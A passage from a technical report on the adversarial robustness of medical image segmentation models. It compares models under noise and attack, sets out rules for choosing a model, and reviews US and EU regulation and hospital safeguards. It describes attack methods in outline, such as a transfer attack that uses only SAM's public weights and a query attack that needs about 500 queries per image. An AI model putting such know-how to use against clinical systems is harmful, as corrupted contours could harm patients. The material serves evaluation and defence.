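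Long and colleagues also fine-tuned SAM on adversarial examples. Their own method splits a layer's weights into patterns of different strengths, keeps the patterns fixed, and adjusts only 512 of the strengths. The table gives mean IoU (%) on PASCAL VOC.

| Weights adjusted | Clean, box prompt | Under combined attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 6.4 |
| Nearly all | 38.2 | 8.7 |
| LoRA | 63.4 | 27.0 |
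| 512 strengths | 80.9 | 35.0 |

LoRA beat fine-tuning nearly all the weights here, the opposite of the result in *MedFM-Robust*. Long and colleagues suspect that the broader fine-tuning overfitted the adversarial images, which would also explain its low score on clean images. The two studies used different images and training goals, so the contrast does not prove that degradation and attack favour different strategies. But a developer cannot assume that advice to fine-tune all the weights against degradation also holds against attack. The defence scores may be too high, because Long and colleagues appear to have tested on adversarial examples computed against the original SAM.

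Two models are called RobustSAM, which adds to the confusion. The one that supplied RobustMedSAM's decoder tolerates degraded photographs, while the one from Long and colleagues resists adversarial attacks. A buyer needs to know which kind of robustness a product's developers tested.

*Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation* attacked CLIPSeg, which takes a written description as its prompt, after fine-tuning it with adapters for each dataset. Forty steps of PGD with a budget of 0.01 (about 2.5/255) lowered Dice from 0.90 to 0.47 on heart ultrasound, but only from 0.92 to 0.89 on skin images.

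The skin result is unlikely to show real robustness. Even with a budget of half the intensity range, PGD left a Dice of 0.83, while single-step FGSM left 0.74. On bowel polyps, the model scored higher at a budget of 0.03 than at 0.01, although an attacker with the larger budget could have reused the smaller change. Both results suggest that PGD was badly tuned.

*Benchmarking the robustness of segmentation methods* trained five models on breast ultrasound and then attacked them. Two convolutional networks kept more of their accuracy than the other three, which were SAM, a lighter version of SAM, and a transformer. SAM's large-scale training on photographs therefore did not make it the most robust of the five.

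### An attack that needs only SAM's public weights

Anyone can download SAM, which gives an attacker a head start against models built from it. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, attacked a version fine-tuned with LoRA to segment organs in abdominal CT. They used neither its weights nor its training data. Their method has two stages:

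1. Using 20,000 everyday photographs, learn a single perturbation that disrupts the original SAM's encoder on most images.
2. Starting from that perturbation, alter the CT image so that SAM's features for it move as far as possible from the original features. Random variation in the gradients makes the result depend less on SAM's exact weights, which fine-tuning has changed.

With a budget of 10/255 and ten steps, the attack lowered the medical model's mean Dice from 0.819 to 0.052. An existing method, which repeats FGSM with momentum, lowered it to 0.408. Adding only the random variation to that method lowered the score to 0.063, so the random variation accounts for most of the difference between the two attacks.

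Pixel attacks barely transferred between most of the six volumetric models, and Malik and colleagues found that they did not transfer to SAM-Med3D either. Those attacks were made on networks trained separately from their targets, whereas a model fine-tuned from SAM keeps much of SAM's encoder. LoRA may preserve more of SAM's weakness to attack than full fine-tuning does, because it leaves the original weights in place, but Xia and colleagues did not compare the two.

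Later attacks are even stronger, at least outside medicine. The attack in *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the share of roads that a SAM-based mapping model found from 68% to 20%, while the method from Xia and colleagues reduced it to 23%. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) study universal attacks, in which one perturbation works on many images. The CLIPSeg study looked for such a perturbation for medical images and did not find one.

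No one appears to have published an attack on MedSAM or SAM-Med2D in their released form. Both descend from SAM, so the abdominal CT result is a reason to test them against attack before assuming they are safe, though their much heavier medical training may have changed the encoder enough to weaken the attack.

### Why noise and attacks can rank models differently

A simple approximation shows how two models can tolerate noise equally well and still differ under attack. Let g be the gradient of one output score with respect to the image. For small changes, the score typically moves by the first amount below under random noise with standard deviation σ, and by at most the second under an attack with budget ε:

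$$\text{noise: }\sigma\,\|g\|_2\qquad\qquad\text{attack: }\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The first norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, and the second is the sum of their absolute values. If the gradient is spread evenly over k pixels, the second norm is √k times the first. So if two models respond equally to noise, but one has its gradient spread evenly over 100 pixels and the other over 10,000, the attack can move the score of the 10,000-pixel model ten times as far.

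This explains the contrast on abdominal CT. Basu's strongest noise had a standard deviation of 25 grey levels, while the attack on the fine-tuned SAM could change each pixel by at most 10. The noise was larger, but its effects mostly cancelled out.

A bad result under noise is more informative about attacks than a good one. If random changes within the attack budget ruin a contour, an attacker can do at least as much damage by copying them. Good performance under attack does not guarantee tolerance of degradation, because blur, a metal streak or a shift in contrast can change pixels by far more than 8/255.

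### Which test matters more in a hospital

The case for testing degradation first is that every hospital has imperfect images, whereas nobody has documented an attack on a segmentation model in clinical use. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (2026) cites work by Mårtensson and colleagues, who found that a model performed much worse on MRI scans from scanners and protocols unlike those in its training data. The oncologists' ratings of lymph node tumours show that artefacts can make contours unusable without an attack. Attack scores are a poor substitute for testing on degraded images, since in work on photographs they did little to improve predictions of performance on data from new sources once clean accuracy was known.

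The opposing argument is that a degradation test covers only the faults its designers thought to simulate. An attack searches for the changes that do the most harm and can find weaknesses that no list of artefacts would reveal, but ordinary scans may never expose these weaknesses.

For most hospitals, testing a model on degraded images is more urgent than testing it against deliberate attacks. The degraded images should preferably be real poor-quality scans, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial corruptions still need checking against real artefacts. But passing this test is not evidence that a model resists attacks, so a hospital that needs such resistance has to test for it separately.

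A few studies have tested the same segmentation models under both ordinary degradation and adversarial attack. The brain MRI study and Malik and colleagues both used random noise as a control. In the brain MRI study, U-Net clearly beat SegNet under noise but not under attack. For photographs, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* tested models under both common corruptions and attacks. None of the MedSAM or SAM-Med2D studies described here tested both. *MedFM-Robust* already reports clean and degraded scores for 11 combinations of model and fine-tuning strategy, and attacking the same combinations would show whether their ranking also holds under attack.

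## Turning two scores into one choice

A developer who has measured every candidate's Dice on clean scans and under attack still has to pick one model. Several simple rules can combine the two scores, and the published results for the BTCV abdominal scans show how far these rules agree. Malik and colleagues did not pick a best model from these results, so the selections and break-even points below are new calculations. BTCV scores are in hundredths. The PGD attack has a budget of 8/255, and VAFA is the compression attack at its main setting.

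| Model | Clean Dice | Dice under PGD | Dice under VAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegResNet | 80.84 | 20.11 | 22.00 |
| UMamba-B | 78.37 | 30.08 | 16.65 |
| SwinUNETR | 78.07 | 54.09 | 24.30 |
| UMamba-E | 77.06 | 29.51 | 16.45 |
| UNet | 75.72 | 32.06 | 19.49 |
| UNETR | 72.53 | 48.01 | 26.68 |

### Dropping models that lose on both scores

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. SwinUNETR beats UMamba-E, UNet and UNETR on both clean scans and scans attacked with PGD, which leaves SegResNet, UMamba-B and SwinUNETR. A developer can drop the other three without deciding how to weigh robustness against accuracy.

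Small errors in the scores can keep a weak model on the Pareto front. UMamba-B stays on it because its clean Dice is 0.30 points higher than SwinUNETR's, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty, even though it is 24 points worse under PGD. It makes sense to treat gaps this small as ties and drop UMamba-B as well.

The front shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose. Bunzel (2026) deliberately leaves that choice open in *VanillaBench*. The benchmark compares 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones and reports both scores separately, because the trade-off is "inherently two-dimensional".

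### Setting a floor for clean accuracy

A floor rule sets a minimum clean score, then selects the model that performs best under attack from those that meet it. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) applies the same idea to training a classifier, where the goal is to maximize robustness while keeping accuracy on legitimate inputs above a threshold.

If the developer accepts a loss of at most 2 points from the best clean Dice, the floor is 78.84 and only SegResNet qualifies. A tolerance of 2.5 points also admits UMamba-B but not SwinUNETR, so the developer would choose UMamba-B, the model that looked easiest to drop. With a tolerance of 3 points, the floor drops to 77.84 and the developer would choose SwinUNETR.

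The test sets are too small for such fine distinctions. With 12 test scans, the standard error of the difference between two models' clean Dice is about 4.8 points. Dietrich and McShannon used 31 thyroid clips, but with a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error of one model's mean is still about 3.6 points.

The result also depends on which model sets the accuracy floor. In *VanillaBench*, the 98 classifiers trained to resist changes of 8/255 to small photographs had clean accuracy averaging 12.0 points below the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. This matters for the BTCV comparison, which omits nnU-Net. On clean scans in the M3DA benchmark, nnU-Net led SwinUNETR by 4.4 points. If it had a similar lead on BTCV, SwinUNETR would miss a 3-point tolerance. A fixed floor based on what the clinic needs avoids this problem.

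*MISeg-Agent* (2026), which routes 3D scans to pretrained segmentation models, uses a coarser quality cutoff. Its "balanced" setting keeps only the models in the highest quality grade, then compares their Dice on difficult cases and their use of computing resources. A developer could add Dice under attack to the second step. Broad grades make it less likely that a difference of a fraction of a point decides which model is chosen.

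### Weighting the scores by the expected share of attacks

If attackers alter a share p of the scans, a model with clean Dice C and Dice under attack A has an expected Dice of

$$E=(1-p)\,C+p\,A$$

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, use this formula for the accuracy of classifiers. Let ΔC be the more accurate model's lead on clean scans and ΔA the more robust model's lead under attack. The two models break even when

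$$p^*=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C+\Delta A}$$

SegResNet and SwinUNETR have equal expected Dice when attackers alter 2.77/(2.77 + 33.98), or about 7.5%, of scans. SegResNet has the higher expected Dice below that share, and SwinUNETR above it.

UMamba-B is never the best choice under this rule. At the break-even point, SegResNet and SwinUNETR both have an expected Dice of 76.3, while UMamba-B has 74.7. UMamba-B overtakes SegResNet only when attackers alter 20% of scans, and at that rate SwinUNETR scores well above both. On a plot of clean Dice against Dice under attack, UMamba-B lies below the straight line between SegResNet and SwinUNETR, so no weighting of the two scores can rank it first.

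In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes the same pattern in three classifiers of everyday photographs. The most robust one beat the undefended one only if attackers altered at least about 7.1% of inputs. The third, also defended, was not the best at any share of altered inputs, although it looked like a reasonable compromise, with higher clean accuracy than the most robust one.

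The choice between the brain MRI networks is much easier. U-Net's mean Dice was 0.001 higher than DenseNet's on clean scans and 0.214 lower under attack, so the break-even share is 0.001/0.215, or about 0.5%. Even with no attacks, choosing DenseNet would lower mean Dice by only 0.001.

The break-even share is uncertain because the clean scores are uncertain. If SegResNet's true lead over SwinUNETR on clean scans were one standard error larger, the break-even share would rise from 7.5% to 18%. If it were one standard error smaller, SwinUNETR would be better on clean scans too, and would be the better choice at every share.

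### Adding ranks and preparing for the worst case

Another approach is to add each model's rank on clean scans to its rank under attack and choose the lowest total. Under PGD, SwinUNETR has the lowest total at 4 (third on clean scans, first under attack), ahead of UMamba-B with 6 and SegResNet with 7.

That win depends entirely on the three dominated models, which nobody should choose. Without them, SegResNet ranks first on clean scans and third under PGD, UMamba-B ranks second on both, and SwinUNETR ranks third on clean scans and first under PGD, so all three have a rank sum of 4. Rank sums also give a 0.30-point lead on clean scans the same weight as a 6-point lead under PGD. The weighted mean avoids both problems because it compares two models using only their own scores.

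A worst-case rule selects the model whose lowest score across all conditions is highest. With only clean scans and PGD, it selects SwinUNETR. With clean scans and all four attacks in the study, it selects UNETR, whose lowest score is 26.68, compared with 24.30 for SwinUNETR. Choosing UNETR over SwinUNETR would lose the developer 5.5 points of clean Dice and gain 2.4 points in the worst case. Clean Dice does not affect the rule's choice, because every model scores lower under every attack than on clean scans.

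A less extreme version measures how far each model falls behind the best one in each condition, then picks the model whose largest shortfall is smallest. Across clean scans and the four attacks, SwinUNETR is at most 2.77 points behind the best model, while UNETR is up to 9.0 points behind and SegResNet up to 34. For a developer who cannot estimate how often attacks will occur, this is a stronger argument for SwinUNETR than its rank total.

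### How the attack changes the choice

Replacing PGD with VAFA changes the outcome of most of these rules:

| Rule | Choice with PGD | Choice with VAFA |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto front | SegResNet, UMamba-B, SwinUNETR | SegResNet, SwinUNETR, UNETR |
| Floor 2 points below the best clean Dice | SegResNet | SegResNet |
| Floor 3 points below the best clean Dice | SwinUNETR | SwinUNETR |
| Weighted mean, 10% of scans attacked | SwinUNETR | SegResNet |
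| Lowest sum of ranks | SwinUNETR | SegResNet |
| Best worst case, clean and this attack | SwinUNETR | UNETR |

The choice of rule matters more when resistance to attack is measured with VAFA than with PGD. Most of the rules favour SwinUNETR with PGD, but they lead to three different models with VAFA.

The break-even share varies just as much. The next table shows how common attacks must be before SegResNet loses its lead in expected Dice. In the last two rows, the attacker has only UNet's weights, so UNet is not a candidate.

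| Attack | SegResNet | SwinUNETR | Share at which SegResNet loses the lead | New leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 59.97 | 58.80 | Never | – |
| PGD, 4/255 | 49.49 | 66.37 | 14% | SwinUNETR |
| PGD, 8/255 | 20.11 | 54.09 | 7.5% | SwinUNETR |
| VAFA, maximum table entry 20 | 51.44 | 54.22 | 13% | UMamba-B |
| VAFA, maximum table entry 30 | 22.00 | 24.30 | 55% | SwinUNETR |
| PGD made on UNet, 8/255 | 79.78 | 76.89 | Never | – |
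| VAFA made on UNet, maximum 30 | 34.39 | 41.48 | 28% | SwinUNETR |

At the stronger VAFA setting, UNETR becomes a better choice than SwinUNETR once attackers alter 70% of scans. The shares of altered scans at which the best choice changes are so high that SegResNet is the sensible choice for almost any hospital worried only about VAFA. SegResNet does badly under this attack, but so do its rivals, so a hospital would gain little robustness by giving up accuracy on unaltered scans.

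UMamba-B's score of 68.22 under the weaker VAFA setting needs checking. The score drops to 16.65 under the stronger setting, whereas on the other three datasets the same change moves it by less than 5 points.

The developer should therefore decide which attacks are plausible before choosing a rule. If the weights are public, the white-box rows apply. If the weights are secret and the attacker can use only adversarial examples made with PGD on another model, SegResNet remains the best choice no matter how common attacks are.

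### What expected Dice leaves out

The weighted mean treats a point of Dice lost to an attack as no worse than a point lost to an ordinary error. Raff and colleagues call equal costs unrealistic. In their example, a bank that approves a bad loan by mistake may recover the money, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad, so the costs could differ by orders of magnitude. If a point lost under attack does k times as much harm, the break-even share becomes

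$$p^*=\frac{\Delta C}{\Delta C+k\,\Delta A}$$

With k = 10, the share for SegResNet and SwinUNETR under PGD falls from 7.5% to 0.8%. The argument can also favour the more accurate model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

Harm is not proportional to lost Dice either. Suppose clinicians redraw every contour that scores below 0.60. They might then redraw most contours from both SwinUNETR, which averages 0.54 under PGD, and SegResNet, which averages 0.20, so SwinUNETR's 34-point advantage would save little work. If clinicians check contours by eye, the higher-scoring model could even be more dangerous, because they may accept a roughly correct contour but would reject an absurd one.

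Mean Dice can also hide bad contours, so developers could ask clinicians what makes a contour usable, then replace mean Dice in the formula with the share of usable contours.

The choice is also harder because attackers decide when and whom to attack. Goodfellow points out that more vulnerable models may attract more attacks, and that someone who finds one successful input can submit it repeatedly. If attackers would target SegResNet but not SwinUNETR, the break-even share under PGD would drop to 2.77/60.73, or 4.6%. Attackers can also pick the patients whose contours are easiest to corrupt. If they do, mean Dice over a random sample of attacked scans understates the damage, and a low percentile of Dice is a better guide.

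Samsinger and colleagues treat the decision as a game between a defender who chooses a model and an attacker who chooses whether to attack. If attacks require few resources and failed attempts go unpunished, a rational attacker always attacks. The share of altered inputs then equals the share that the attacker controls. In their photograph-classifier example, the ordinary model is better if that share is below about 17%, and they suggest a realistic share could be as low as 1%. The ordinary model may therefore be the right choice even when the defender is certain that attacks will come.

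When an attack is worthwhile against the ordinary model but not the robust one, the game can have a different solution, in which the attacker attacks just often enough to keep the share of scans attacked at the break-even point and the defender switches between the models at random. Few hospitals would want contours from a randomly chosen model, since a change of model between two scans could look like a change in the tumour.

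It helps a hospital to estimate how many scans an attacker could alter. If the attacker could alter 1% of them and has the weights needed for PGD, SegResNet is the better choice when all errors are equally harmful, but SwinUNETR is better when errors under attack are ten times as harmful as other errors.

### Searching for a network that does well on both

A developer who chooses among finished models is limited to the trade-offs those models offer. Neural architecture search instead uses software to try many network designs, and a few such searches also test how well the designs resist adversarial attacks.

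*RobMedNAS* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) searched for U-Net designs that convert brain MRI into synthetic CT images, a task related to segmentation. The search space held about 3.4 × 10²⁶ designs. Each search trained 200 of them briefly on data from six patients and scored them only on images altered with FGSM. One version picked designs at random, while a guided version used earlier results to choose what to try next. The table gives the Dice overlap between regions in the synthetic and real CT images.

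| Network | Bone, clean | Bone, FGSM | Soft tissue, clean | Soft tissue, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed U-Net | 0.786 | 0.539 | 0.921 | 0.839 |
| The same U-Net, adversarially trained | 0.775 | 0.742 | 0.908 | 0.900 |
| Best from random search | 0.801 | 0.678 | 0.920 | 0.884 |
| Best from guided search | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.920 | 0.905 |

Without adversarial training, both searches found designs that were much more robust than the hand-designed network. These designs lost almost no clean accuracy, even though the search score did not include it.

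The best network still depends on the tissue. For soft tissue, the guided search's network beats the adversarially trained U-Net on both scores and has the highest expected Dice once attackers alter more than 1.5% of images. For bone, the random search's network is best until attackers alter more than 29% of images, after which the adversarially trained U-Net is best. These figures apply only to FGSM, the one attack in the study, and a stronger attack could change them.

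A search can also pursue both goals directly. Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, present ARNAS, which searches for image classifiers suited to adversarial training. Earlier searches often added the clean and adversarial losses with a fixed weight. ARNAS recalculates the weight at each step. If g₁ is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the design and g₂ that of the adversarial loss, it chooses

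$$\gamma^*=\arg\min_{0\le\gamma\le1}\;\|\gamma\,g_1+(1-\gamma)\,g_2\|_2^2$$

and moves the design against the combined gradient. For example, if g₁ = (2, 0) and g₂ = (0, 1), then γ* = 0.2 and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8). A small step against it lowers both losses at the same rate. If the combined gradient is zero, no small step can lower both, and the search stops there.

This still requires a judgement about how to weigh the two goals. Ou and colleagues multiply the adversarial loss by 0.1 before combining the gradients, and a different multiplier would change the direction. After adversarial training, the ARNAS network reached 85.9% clean accuracy and 52.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The hand-designed DenseNet-121 had the same clean accuracy but only 47.5% under AutoAttack.

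In *Bi-fidelity Evolutionary Multiobjective Search for Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Architectures*, Liu, Cheng and Jin (2022) prefer to search for a whole Pareto front because they consider it more efficient than reducing the goals to a weighted sum. A full front also keeps designs like UMamba-B, which no weighted sum would select but a rule that sets a minimum score might.

Recent searches for medical segmentation networks focus on other goals. *Optimizing Neural Network Architecture for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) aims for accuracy, a shorter search and lower memory use. *Efficient Search of Implantable Adaptive Cells for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) says that high accuracy alone is not enough, but its main aim is to make the search more efficient.

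### Guarding against a lucky winner

The winner of a comparison tends to look better than it is, because luck helps a model win. If 15 networks are equally good and their scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.02, the top scorer will appear about 0.035 better than it is. Zhang and colleagues ran each search 15 times, kept the network that did best under attack on seven test patients, and reported its scores on those same patients. The hand-designed U-Net had no such advantage, so the search probably helps less than it appears to in the table.

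Developers can avoid this by dividing patients into three groups. They train the candidates on the first, compare them on the second (the validation set), and test only the best one on the third. Malik and colleagues ran their attacks on validation sets, so a developer who chooses a model from their results needs new scans to estimate how well it will perform.

The validation set should include attacked scans if robustness is a goal. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested this in simulations with 400 observations, using either attacked or ordinary validation data to set how much a classifier smoothed its predictions. The classifier tuned on attacked data performed better under attack, by a margin that grew with the attack's strength, and made only modestly more errors on clean data.

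The final test should also include attacks that were not used to select the model. In a comparison of 11 networks by Ou and colleagues, ABanditNAS had the highest accuracy both on clean images (90.6%) and under FGSM (81.3%), so any of the rules above would have selected it. Its accuracy was 50.5% under 20 steps of PGD and 16.0% under AutoAttack, where it was the lowest of the 11.

The break-even share can be misleading even when the choice of model is correct. If a stronger attack lowered SwinUNETR's Dice from 54 to 35 and left SegResNet's at 20, the share would rise from 7.5% to about 16%.

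Developers can also bootstrap the choice, much as the ROBUST-MIS organisers did with their rankings. They resample whole patients from the validation set, keep each patient's clean and attacked results together, and apply the selection rule to each new set. The share of sets in which a model wins shows how much the choice depends on which patients are in the validation set.

On BTCV, the 3-point floor would probably fail this check. Assuming the typical spread of Dice scores used earlier, SwinUNETR would miss the floor in roughly half of the resamples. It would keep its lead under PGD in nearly all of them, so a rule that gives PGD substantial weight would be far more stable. Resampling patients doesn't measure variation between training runs, so developers should also retrain the leading candidates with several random seeds. If the winner keeps changing, they need more scans or a reason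 other than these two scores to prefer one model.

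## What clinical deployment asks of the chosen model

A model that scores well on both measures may still not be ready for patients. The main US and EU documents on medical AI list adversarial examples as a risk, but they set no minimum Dice score, on clean scans or under attack, and prescribe no particular attack test. Manufacturers therefore decide how thoroughly to test for this risk, and buyers have to find out what testing they did.

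### US guidance

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit before they sell AI-enabled device software. On 2 October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA had made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months, after putting it on a lower-priority list the year before. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

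The FDA's draft covers generalisation in detail. The agency generally wants test data from sites not involved in development, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also wants results for subgroups of patients and scanners, and a description of any quality checks on incoming images. Most of the adversarial studies would not meet these expectations. Malik and colleagues, for example, attacked each model on held-out scans from the dataset used to train it.

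The draft's cybersecurity section lists threats that include model evasion, which means crafting inputs to deceive a model, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* notes that the list applies to submissions for "cyber devices", the US legal term for devices with software that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to attack. That would cover most segmentation software on a hospital network.

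The FDA's separate guidance on device security, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), is final and was issued on 3 February 2026 to replace a June 2025 version. Like the AI draft, it is nonbinding, so neither document can require an attack test on its own. Ordinary security testing is also a poor substitute for an attack test. In a penetration test, testers try to break into the device or its network. An adversarial scan is a valid image file that arrives in the normal way, so a device could pass the penetration test and still lose most of its Dice score under PGD.

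FDA reviewers may ask for more than the guidance suggests. *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes a "dramatic increase" in security questions about AI devices, including products that never connect to the internet. However, its examples concern data control, poisoned training data and access to personal data, not adversarial scans.

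### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding but does not yet apply to medical devices. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Manufacturers must take measures "where appropriate" against attacks that include adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical threshold and specifies no test, leaving the methods of measurement to benchmarks and technical standards.

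Those standards are late, which is one reason the EU postponed the rules. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk requirements apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. A device already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities, which might include software made for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

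Article 13 of the Act could help buyers more directly, because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the manufacturer tested. A hospital might then see, for example, a model's Dice score on clean scans and its score under attack. But without a common test, one manufacturer could report a score under single-step FGSM and another under several hundred steps of a stronger attack.

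Medical devices may also get different rules before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a December 2025 European Commission proposal to make device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision of device law in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). If the Commission's approach is adopted, Article 15 may apply to segmentation software only indirectly.

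### A taxonomy of attacks and a checklist for studies

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is useful for writing a threat model, though it is voluntary and has no pass mark. It classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, the attack on the thyroid ultrasound model was an evasion attack by someone with query access. Planting altered scans in the training data would be a poisoning attack. The Dice score under attack measures only resistance to evasion, so a poisoned model could still score well.

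Researchers have their own checklist for segmentation studies, *RIDGE* (Maleki, Moy and colleagues, 2024), with 46 items on making results reproducible and models more general. *RIDGE* defines robustness as consistent performance despite minor changes to the input. That definition would include adversarial examples, but the tests it recommends concern noise, artefacts and differences between scanners, so researchers could complete the whole checklist without testing their model against adversarial attacks.

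Maleki and colleagues recommend external test data, confidence intervals, a plot of lesion sizes and a look at the worst cases. The adversarial comparisons of medical models lack most of these, and adding them would improve such studies.

Another recommendation is to publish the trained model where possible, so that others can test it on their own scans. This creates a security problem because it also gives attackers the weights, and PGD did far more damage to the volumetric models when computed on their own weights than on another model's. Fine-tuning a published model before deployment may not help, because Xia and colleagues successfully attacked a fine-tuned version of SAM using only SAM's public weights.

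### How a lower Dice score becomes clinical harm

The same Dice score can result from errors with very different consequences. Suppose a scan contains a spherical tumour 20 mm across. Any one of these errors gives a Dice of 0.84:

| Error | Dice | Error in total tumour volume |
|---|---|---|
| The contour is 1 mm too tight all round | 0.84 | −27% |
| The contour has the right size but is 2.1 mm to one side | 0.84 | 0% |
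| The contour is perfect, but the model misses a second tumour 14.4 mm across | 0.84 | −27% |

For the tight contour, the predicted volume is 0.9³ = 0.729 of the true volume, so Dice is 2 × 0.729/1.729 = 0.84.

In radiotherapy, the shifted contour might do little harm, because planners usually add a margin of several millimetres around the target. That margin must also cover movement and positioning errors, so it will not always be enough. If the tight contour came from a follow-up scan, an unchanged tumour would appear to have lost a quarter of its volume and 10% of its diameter. Oncologists conventionally require a 30% fall in diameter for a partial response, so the error would change the assessment mainly in borderline cases. The missed tumour could go untreated.

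Maleki and colleagues warn that a model prone to this last kind of error can have a high Dice score and still be "medically unreliable". Attacks may make such errors more common, since small objects in photographs disappeared first under attack.

Whether a model's error reaches the patient depends on whether the reviewer catches it. In the head and neck study by Søbstad and colleagues, corrections made the model's contours about as good as hand-drawn ones. But those contours were of healthy organs, which the reviewer knows must be in the scan, so a missing brainstem outline is obvious. A reviewer does not know how many metastases to expect, so one the model missed is probably much easier to overlook.

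There is little direct evidence on how Dice relates to treatment. In the head and neck study, a small gap in Dice went with a small difference in dose. The model's uncorrected contours scored 0.04 lower than hand-drawn ones across 12 organs, and the maximum dose to the brainstem was on average 0.54 Gy further from the reference, which is less than 1% of the dose in a typical treatment. These were ordinary errors, so the result cannot be extended to the Dice losses of 0.30 or more that attacks cause.

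Developers could measure the harm directly by planning a treatment on the contour the model draws under attack and calculating the dose to the true tumour and organs. For tumour monitoring, Maleki and colleagues suggest a Bland–Altman plot, which shows the difference between two measurements against their average. A plot of tumour volumes under attack would show whether the model tends to draw tumours too small, which Dice cannot show.

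### Controlling access and checking images

A hospital or manufacturer can also make attacks harder without changing the model, by limiting how many near-identical images each account can submit. The thyroid attack used 500 queries per image. At a limit of 20 a day, it would take 25 days from one account, and staff would have time to notice and investigate. An attacker with several accounts could go faster. Hiding the model's probabilities is not enough, because the thyroid attack worked on a model that returned only a mask.

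Query limits do nothing against transfer attacks. Keeping the weights secret helps against PGD, which transferred poorly between most of the volumetric models. It helps much less against VAFA, the compression attack.

Checking that nobody has altered the image protects against both kinds of attack if the alteration happens after capture. Finlayson and colleagues proposed comparing hashes, but hospital software may compress, resize or convert a scan before it reaches the model, and each of these steps changes the hash. The hospital therefore has to check the hash before this processing and run the processing where an intruder cannot reach it. An intruder who can replace both the scan and the stored hash would still pass the check. A digital signature prevents this because the scanner signs each image with a secret key that the intruder lacks.

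Cleaning up the image before segmentation can weaken some attacks, but a hospital should be careful about adding this step itself. The FDA draft treats preprocessing as part of the model that the manufacturer describes. A hospital that puts its own denoiser in front of a purchased model is using a combination that the manufacturer has not validated. In the thyroid study, denoising also made nodule outlines larger.

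### Predicting which contours to distrust

Another safeguard is to estimate the quality of every contour and send the doubtful ones to a clinician. Software can learn to do this, but its estimates tend to become unreliable on images from an unfamiliar scanner, where the hospital needs them most. Lennartz and Schultz (2026), in *Adversarial Perturbations Improve Generalization of Confidence Prediction in Medical Image Segmentation*, used adversarial perturbations to make the estimates more dependable:

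1. They trained a U-Net to segment scans and then froze its weights.
2. They trained a second network, the confidence predictor, to estimate the Dice score of each contour from the U-Net's internal activations.
3. They used the gradient of the estimated score to alter the image so that the estimate fell by a chosen average amount.
4. They ran the U-Net on the altered image, measured the real quality of its contour and trained the predictor on the result.
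5. They kept repeating the last two steps as the predictor learned.

The perturbations target the predictor, not the U-Net. Early in training, they lowered the estimated score but hardly changed the contour, so the predictor was reacting to image patterns that had little effect on the segmentation. Training on the real scores gradually corrected this. In one example from the end of training, Lennartz and Schultz altered an image so that the estimated score fell from 0.92 to 0.70 and the real score fell from 0.90 to 0.81. The predictor was now reacting to a change that did damage the contour, although its estimate fell by more than twice as much as the real score.

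They tested the method on heart and prostate MRI from a variety of scanners. On several unfamiliar ones, the U-Net's segmentations became substantially worse. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training gave estimates that correlated better with the real scores and had a smaller average error. It also improved the order in which the predictor ranked the contours, which they measured with the excess area under the risk–coverage curve:

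$$\text{eAURC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_k-r_k^{*}\right)$$

Here n is the number of contours, r_k is the mean error (1 − Dice) of the k contours that the predictor rates highest, and r*_k is the same mean when the predictor ranks the contours correctly. Suppose four contours have Dice scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. A predictor that ranks them correctly has an eAURC of 0. A predictor that puts the worst contour second has an eAURC of 0.096, because a hospital that accepted only the top two would accept the contour with a Dice score of 0.40.

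Lennartz and Schultz's predictor has a strong competitor in score agreement, which judges a contour by how well several segmentations of the same scan agree. The predictor matched or beat score agreement on several scanners, though not all, and score agreement can take up to about 1,000 times as much computation. The predictor also leaves the U-Net unchanged, so the hospital loses no clean accuracy.

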